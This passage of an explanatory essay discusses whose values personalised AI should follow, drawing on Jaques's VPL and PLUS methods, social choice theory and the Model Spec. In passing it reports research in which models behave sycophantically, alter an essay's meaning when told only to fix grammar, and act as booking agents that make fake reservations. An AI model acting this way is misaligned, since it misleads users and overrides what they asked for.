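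Nam and colleagues count readable summaries as an advantage over VPL's vectors because a user can see which parts of past conversations the system is using. In their abstract, they also promise "greater transparency and user control". The control is still only an idea. They write in their ethics statement that it "would be interesting to consider" letting users edit or remove information, and no users do so in the experiments.

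Letting users edit their summaries would help when a summary was wrong or a user had changed their mind. It would do less to prevent sycophancy, because a user who wants agreement could write that into the summary. A malicious user could also edit the summary, so the system would need some protections that no summary can switch off.

### Influence on the user

Jaques is also concerned with how models change people. In her project for AI2050, the Schmidt Sciences fellowship programme, she aims to train AI that responds safely to any input, adapts to each user and "minimizes any impact it has in changing the user's behavior". She plans to simulate how people might adapt to AI by training language models that adapt to one another.

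Two of these aims can conflict. The health adviser in her lab's curiosity-reward experiments was meant to recommend exercise, and it would be useless if it never changed anyone's behavior. The aim of not changing users makes more sense if it covers only changes they haven't asked for.

Models can cause such changes without any personalisation. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, which Jaques co-wrote, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

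A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using feedback from human experts. They compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did and pushed the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

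In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, an invited talk at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Jaques blames such distortions on how developers train models. She argues that safety training treats the user as "a static environment", when real users respond to the model and change over time. She suggests that methods that adapt to the user as they go "may provide a path" to reducing the distortion. This is plausible, since an assistant that knew the student's opinion might not have changed it. But the essay experiments don't test this, because they used ordinary commercial models.

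Her criticism also applies to VPL and PLUS. If users slowly come to like whatever the model gives them, its predictions of their choices will improve even though it has learned nothing new about what they originally wanted. To detect this, researchers would need to know what people would have done without the model, which the students' own revisions showed in the essay experiment.

### A minimum standard for every user

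Malicious users are a clearer problem. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets and found that personalisation can introduce "up to 20% safety misalignment". *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents another personalised reward model, warns that training only on one person's feedback may amplify extreme preferences. One remedy it proposes is to combine the personalised rewards with a safety model shared by all users.

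Jaques's own safety research suggests a similar answer. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) describes training a model against an opponent that keeps looking for prompts the model handles badly. The model loses if it produces something harmful or refuses a harmless request. Jaques reports up to 95% fewer harmful outputs across a range of tests, with a 5% increase in refusals. In theory, if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the model responds safely to any prompt the opponent can pose.

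This implies a minimum standard that doesn't vary by user. That is an inference, because Jaques doesn't discuss personalisation in the talk. A written profile is part of a chatbot's prompt, so a model that was safe for every prompt would be safe with any profile. A profile could still make the model more careful. For example, a recipe containing peanuts is fine for most people, but not for someone whose profile mentions a peanut allergy.

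Developers would still decide the standard, because it would depend on what the reward model counts as harmful. The standard also wouldn't prevent most of the sycophancy in these experiments, since safety training doesn't usually target outputs like telling someone they were right to snub a friend. Stopping the model from personalising its advice about friendships wouldn't be a good solution either, because good advice on that topic often depends on knowing the person who asks.

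## How does her position answer the question of whose values AI should follow?

Jaques's working answer is that an AI system should follow its user's values, within limits. It combines the VPL paper's aim of adapting to each user with her caution to UW News that models shouldn't personalise everything. Her answer works best when the system's behaviour affects only its user, while most rival answers are stronger when that behaviour also affects other people.

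### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose a population is asked whether adults should live near their parents, and 60% say yes and 40% say no.

- An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, so it sets out the case for both. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
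- A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective. It says yes to someone who puts family duty first and no to someone who puts independence first.
- A distributional model matches the population, so it says yes 60% of the time.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice, because the answer would depend on chance. Overton pluralism suits advice on contested questions, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice can give weak views more weight than they deserve. Steerable pluralism suits customisation, but somebody has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt.

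Jaques's methods, VPL and PLUS, are steerable in Sorensen and colleagues' sense, which means the model receives the user's perspective as an input. They infer that perspective from the user's past choices or conversations, so users don't have to pick a broad label such as "conservative" that could lead the model to stereotype them. But users also don't get to approve the inferred perspective.

The categories can overlap. For example, steering GPT-4o towards one PRISM user's preference for balance made its answer about Jesus cover a wider range of views. Jaques could also use Overton answers as a fallback when a model knows little about its user or might otherwise keep them from hearing alternatives. Sorensen and colleagues favour models that can adapt to many perspectives "within an acceptable range". This is close to her position and leaves the same question open.

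### Five people, one kitchen

In one of the VPL experiments, a simulated robot puts a bowl where its user would like it. The robot can satisfy five people in separate homes by putting the bowl in a different place for each, but if they share one kitchen, the bowl can only go in one place.

Suppose the robot knows exactly how well each place suits each person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the five people can't reach the high shelf.

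| Place | Each of the three who can reach | Each of the two who can't | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High shelf | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Counter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| Low drawer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

The shelf is the majority's first choice, the counter has the highest average, and the drawer is best for whoever does worst. Even complete information about each person's preferences doesn't determine where the robot should put the bowl.

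In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, which studies rules for combining people's preferences. Developers who pool feedback already use such a rule, usually without having chosen it. Choosing one openly would let people debate it, and Conitzer and colleagues expect the result to be fairer and more widely supported.

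Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of the following conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to relax the last condition, so that other options can affect whether A beats B.

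That can cause trouble when two options are nearly identical. Borda count, which standard RLHF implicitly uses, gives each place 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, so the shelf wins with 6 points to the counter's 5 and the drawer's 4. If someone lists the left and right ends of the counter separately, and everyone slightly prefers the left, there are four options and a first choice earns 3 points. The left end then wins by 10 points to the shelf's 9. Conitzer and colleagues think this matters for chatbots, which often produce several very similar responses.

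Jaques could reply that most conversations are more like the separate homes. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech doesn't need the whole country's opinion. Conitzer and colleagues partly agree, and compare the situation to a group choosing a restaurant, which can split up if people disagree strongly.

Personalisation also gives people less reason to misreport their preferences. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third rater gives it 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what they want. Someone with a personal model would gain nothing by misreporting, because false ratings would only make their own model worse.

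But users' choices often affect people outside the conversation. If a user wants help writing a message to humiliate a colleague, the colleague has no profile and no say in the response. Poddar and colleagues contrast VPL with methods that trade off competing objectives, and say that their work "does not aim to reconcile the diversity". That is a reasonable limit for one method, but VPL therefore can't settle decisions that affect several people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes alignment as "establishing fair principles" for including people's diverse values. VPL can supply information about those values, but it can't supply the principles.

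### Principles written by developers

OpenAI's answer is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its five central values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new section explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. The Spec therefore already allows personalisation, and it differs from Jaques's position mainly on who should set the boundaries.

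Written principles can protect people who aren't using the model. The Spec's idea of care includes attention to anyone affected, such as the colleague in the example above. The principles are also public, so outsiders can criticise them. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape".

Jaques could reply that being able to criticise the rules gives people much less power than deciding them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level of authority. Jaques's objection to leaving these decisions to a few corporations still applies.

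OpenAI's Spec also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can tell a user that they may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. VPL and PLUS are built to predict choices, so developers who use them to personalise a system would need to decide when it can act on a prediction and when it should ask. The Spec may not help much with that, since Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers.

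Anthropic relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the "emphasis on character and virtue" in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. A model with good character might cope with situations that no rule or user profile covers. But people disagree about virtue too. Some would expect a good adviser to encourage a daughter to care for her parents, while others would expect support for her plan to move abroad. The model has to favour one of these views or personalise by learning which one suits the daughter, and in either case a company has decided what good character means.

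### Limits from outside the company

Governments could set some of the limits instead. In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), which Poddar and colleagues cite, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose a three-tier system in which national and international bodies set the outer restrictions, organisations add their own, and users personalise the model within those limits.

This is probably the closest of the four alternatives to Jaques's own position, and it is more specific than hers about who should set the limits. In a democracy, citizens can demand reasons for a law, challenge it in court and vote out the people who passed it, but they have no similar power over a company's list of forbidden topics.

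Governments may restrict the people Jaques wants models to serve. Suppose a country bans chatbots from speaking approvingly of gay relationships. A gay user there might get worse answers than under a company's rules, even if most citizens support the ban. Public justification protects this user only if the government has to give reasons that people can accept without sharing the majority's values. Preventing harm to others could meet that test. Jaques could accept the three tiers and still insist on that test for the outer tier.

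### Should AI follow preferences at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role rather than target preferences, and that the people with a stake in the role should agree on those standards. A good doctor, for example, doesn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold even if the patient wants them.

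This explains more clearly what is wrong with sycophancy. A standard for teachers gives them a reason to keep answers short when a student prefers that, but to withhold flattery even when the student wants it.

Jaques could reply that roles leave many choices open. A doctor has to get the dose right, but patients differ in how much they want to know and whether they want their family involved. For the health adviser in her lab's experiments, personalisation was part of doing the job well.

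Her reply doesn't help when people disagree about what a role requires. Some parents want a strict tutor and others want one who never criticises, and both may think they are describing good teaching. A general-purpose chatbot can also act as tutor, doctor and friend to the same person in one afternoon. Agreeing on a standard for each role would require the sort of collective decision that social choice theory studies.

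### A jury of personal reward models

Personal and collective approaches can work together. Conitzer and colleagues suggest predicting how each person would rate a response, then combining the predictions with an explicit rule. Freedman (2026) develops this idea into a full system in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*.

The system starts by learning a small set of reward functions, V, that everyone shares. Each person n then gets a set of weights, w, and a personal reward model:

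R_n = w_n V

If the shared functions measured care and respect for authority, a response's score for someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 would be its care score plus half its respect-for-authority score. Adding a new person requires estimating only their weights, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them.

When the system answers a question, a language model writes several possible responses. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman calls this "democratic filtering".

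As values change, developers collect comparisons from new people and add their models to the jury without relearning the shared functions. Freedman's concern is that a widely used AI system could otherwise hold society to the values of the year in which developers built it. Older jurors eventually leave. If the population's values move by at most δ in each period, and the jury covers the last ω periods, out-of-date jurors add at most

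(ω − 1)δ / 2

to the gap between the jury's values and the population's. For a jury covering five periods, that is 2δ. Covering fewer periods makes the jury more current but also smaller, so it may represent the population less well. Errors in the personal models widen the gap further.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, giving them weights on six moral dimensions such as care, authority and purity. The fitted models ordered pairs of responses correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Juries from a single century usually picked the same response under all four voting rules tested, but juries that mixed the centuries were less consistent. On both gender equality and marriage, two of the rules most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite response, while the other two most often chose the 20th-century jury's. The choice of voting rule can therefore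 change the result even when the jurors stay the same.

Freedman set the simulated people's values by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether such models could vote accurately for real people. Jaques's methods did poorly at predicting new users' choices on PRISM, so ballots based on their predictions would be unreliable. Rankings also leave out how much each person has at stake, so a jury could still side with seven mild supporters over three fierce opponents.

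The system uses individual values to reach a collective decision, then gives everyone the same response, so five people in five separate homes would all have their bowls in the same place. A jury would make more sense for shared decisions and for the limits on personalisation, with something like VPL for the rest. Developers or public bodies would still have to choose the jurors, the voting rule and which decisions count as shared. An explicit vote would at least let outsiders inspect those choices.

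### Living with other people's assistants

Jaques has since co-written *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), about what happens when many AI systems serve different people in the same world. She and her colleagues criticise developers for training AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. They call this approach "solipsistic" because it ignores how other people and systems will react.

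They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI booking systems reserve tables that their users may not need, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done what it was built to do. Personalisation wouldn't prevent this, because the booking systems already serve their own users.

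Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation "self-undermining". Suppose that fake bookings gain a user 3 points if restaurants carry on as before, but the restaurants' response takes away 5. Data from before the response shows a gain of 3, but the user ends up losing 2. They prove that this happens when other people's reactions harm the system's results by more than the direct benefit. They don't show how often real systems meet those conditions, though they cite some likely cases, such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above competitive levels without communicating.

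Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a more capable AI would have trouble predicting how everyone would react, because people change their behaviour in response to predictions. They add that perfect predictions still wouldn't make a decision legitimate, because the people it affects need a chance to contribute what they know, contest the outcome and demand reasons.

The paper's main addition to Jaques's answer is that an AI should consult people even when it can predict their votes. A kitchen robot that could predict how all five residents would vote should still ask them, because one might mention a recent shoulder injury, or they might agree to buy a second bowl. The same reasoning counts against letting Freedman's simulated jury replace discussion among real people.

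Trivedi and colleagues see lasting disagreement about values as a normal part of an open society. They argue that any objective function favours some values over others, and so settles disagreements that a democracy "deliberately leaves open". VPL doesn't give everyone the same objective, but it offers users no way to persuade one another or compromise. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI systems among others that adapt to them, designing institutions alongside the technology, and preserving people's ability to make their own decisions. One such institution might be a restaurant deposit that diners lose if they don't turn up, which would make fake bookings expensive whatever the user wanted.

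The paper only partly fills the gap that personalisation leaves. It explains why serving each user well isn't enough, and why people should take part in decisions that affect them. But it is a research agenda and doesn't say what to do when participants still disagree after talking. Its goal is to help societies reach beneficial arrangements and avoid harmful ones, which requires some way to compare them. The appendix gives two possible measures: the total of everyone's outcomes and the outcome of the worst-off person. In the shared kitchen, the bowl would go on the counter if we maximised the total, but in the drawer if we maximised the outcome of the worst-off person.
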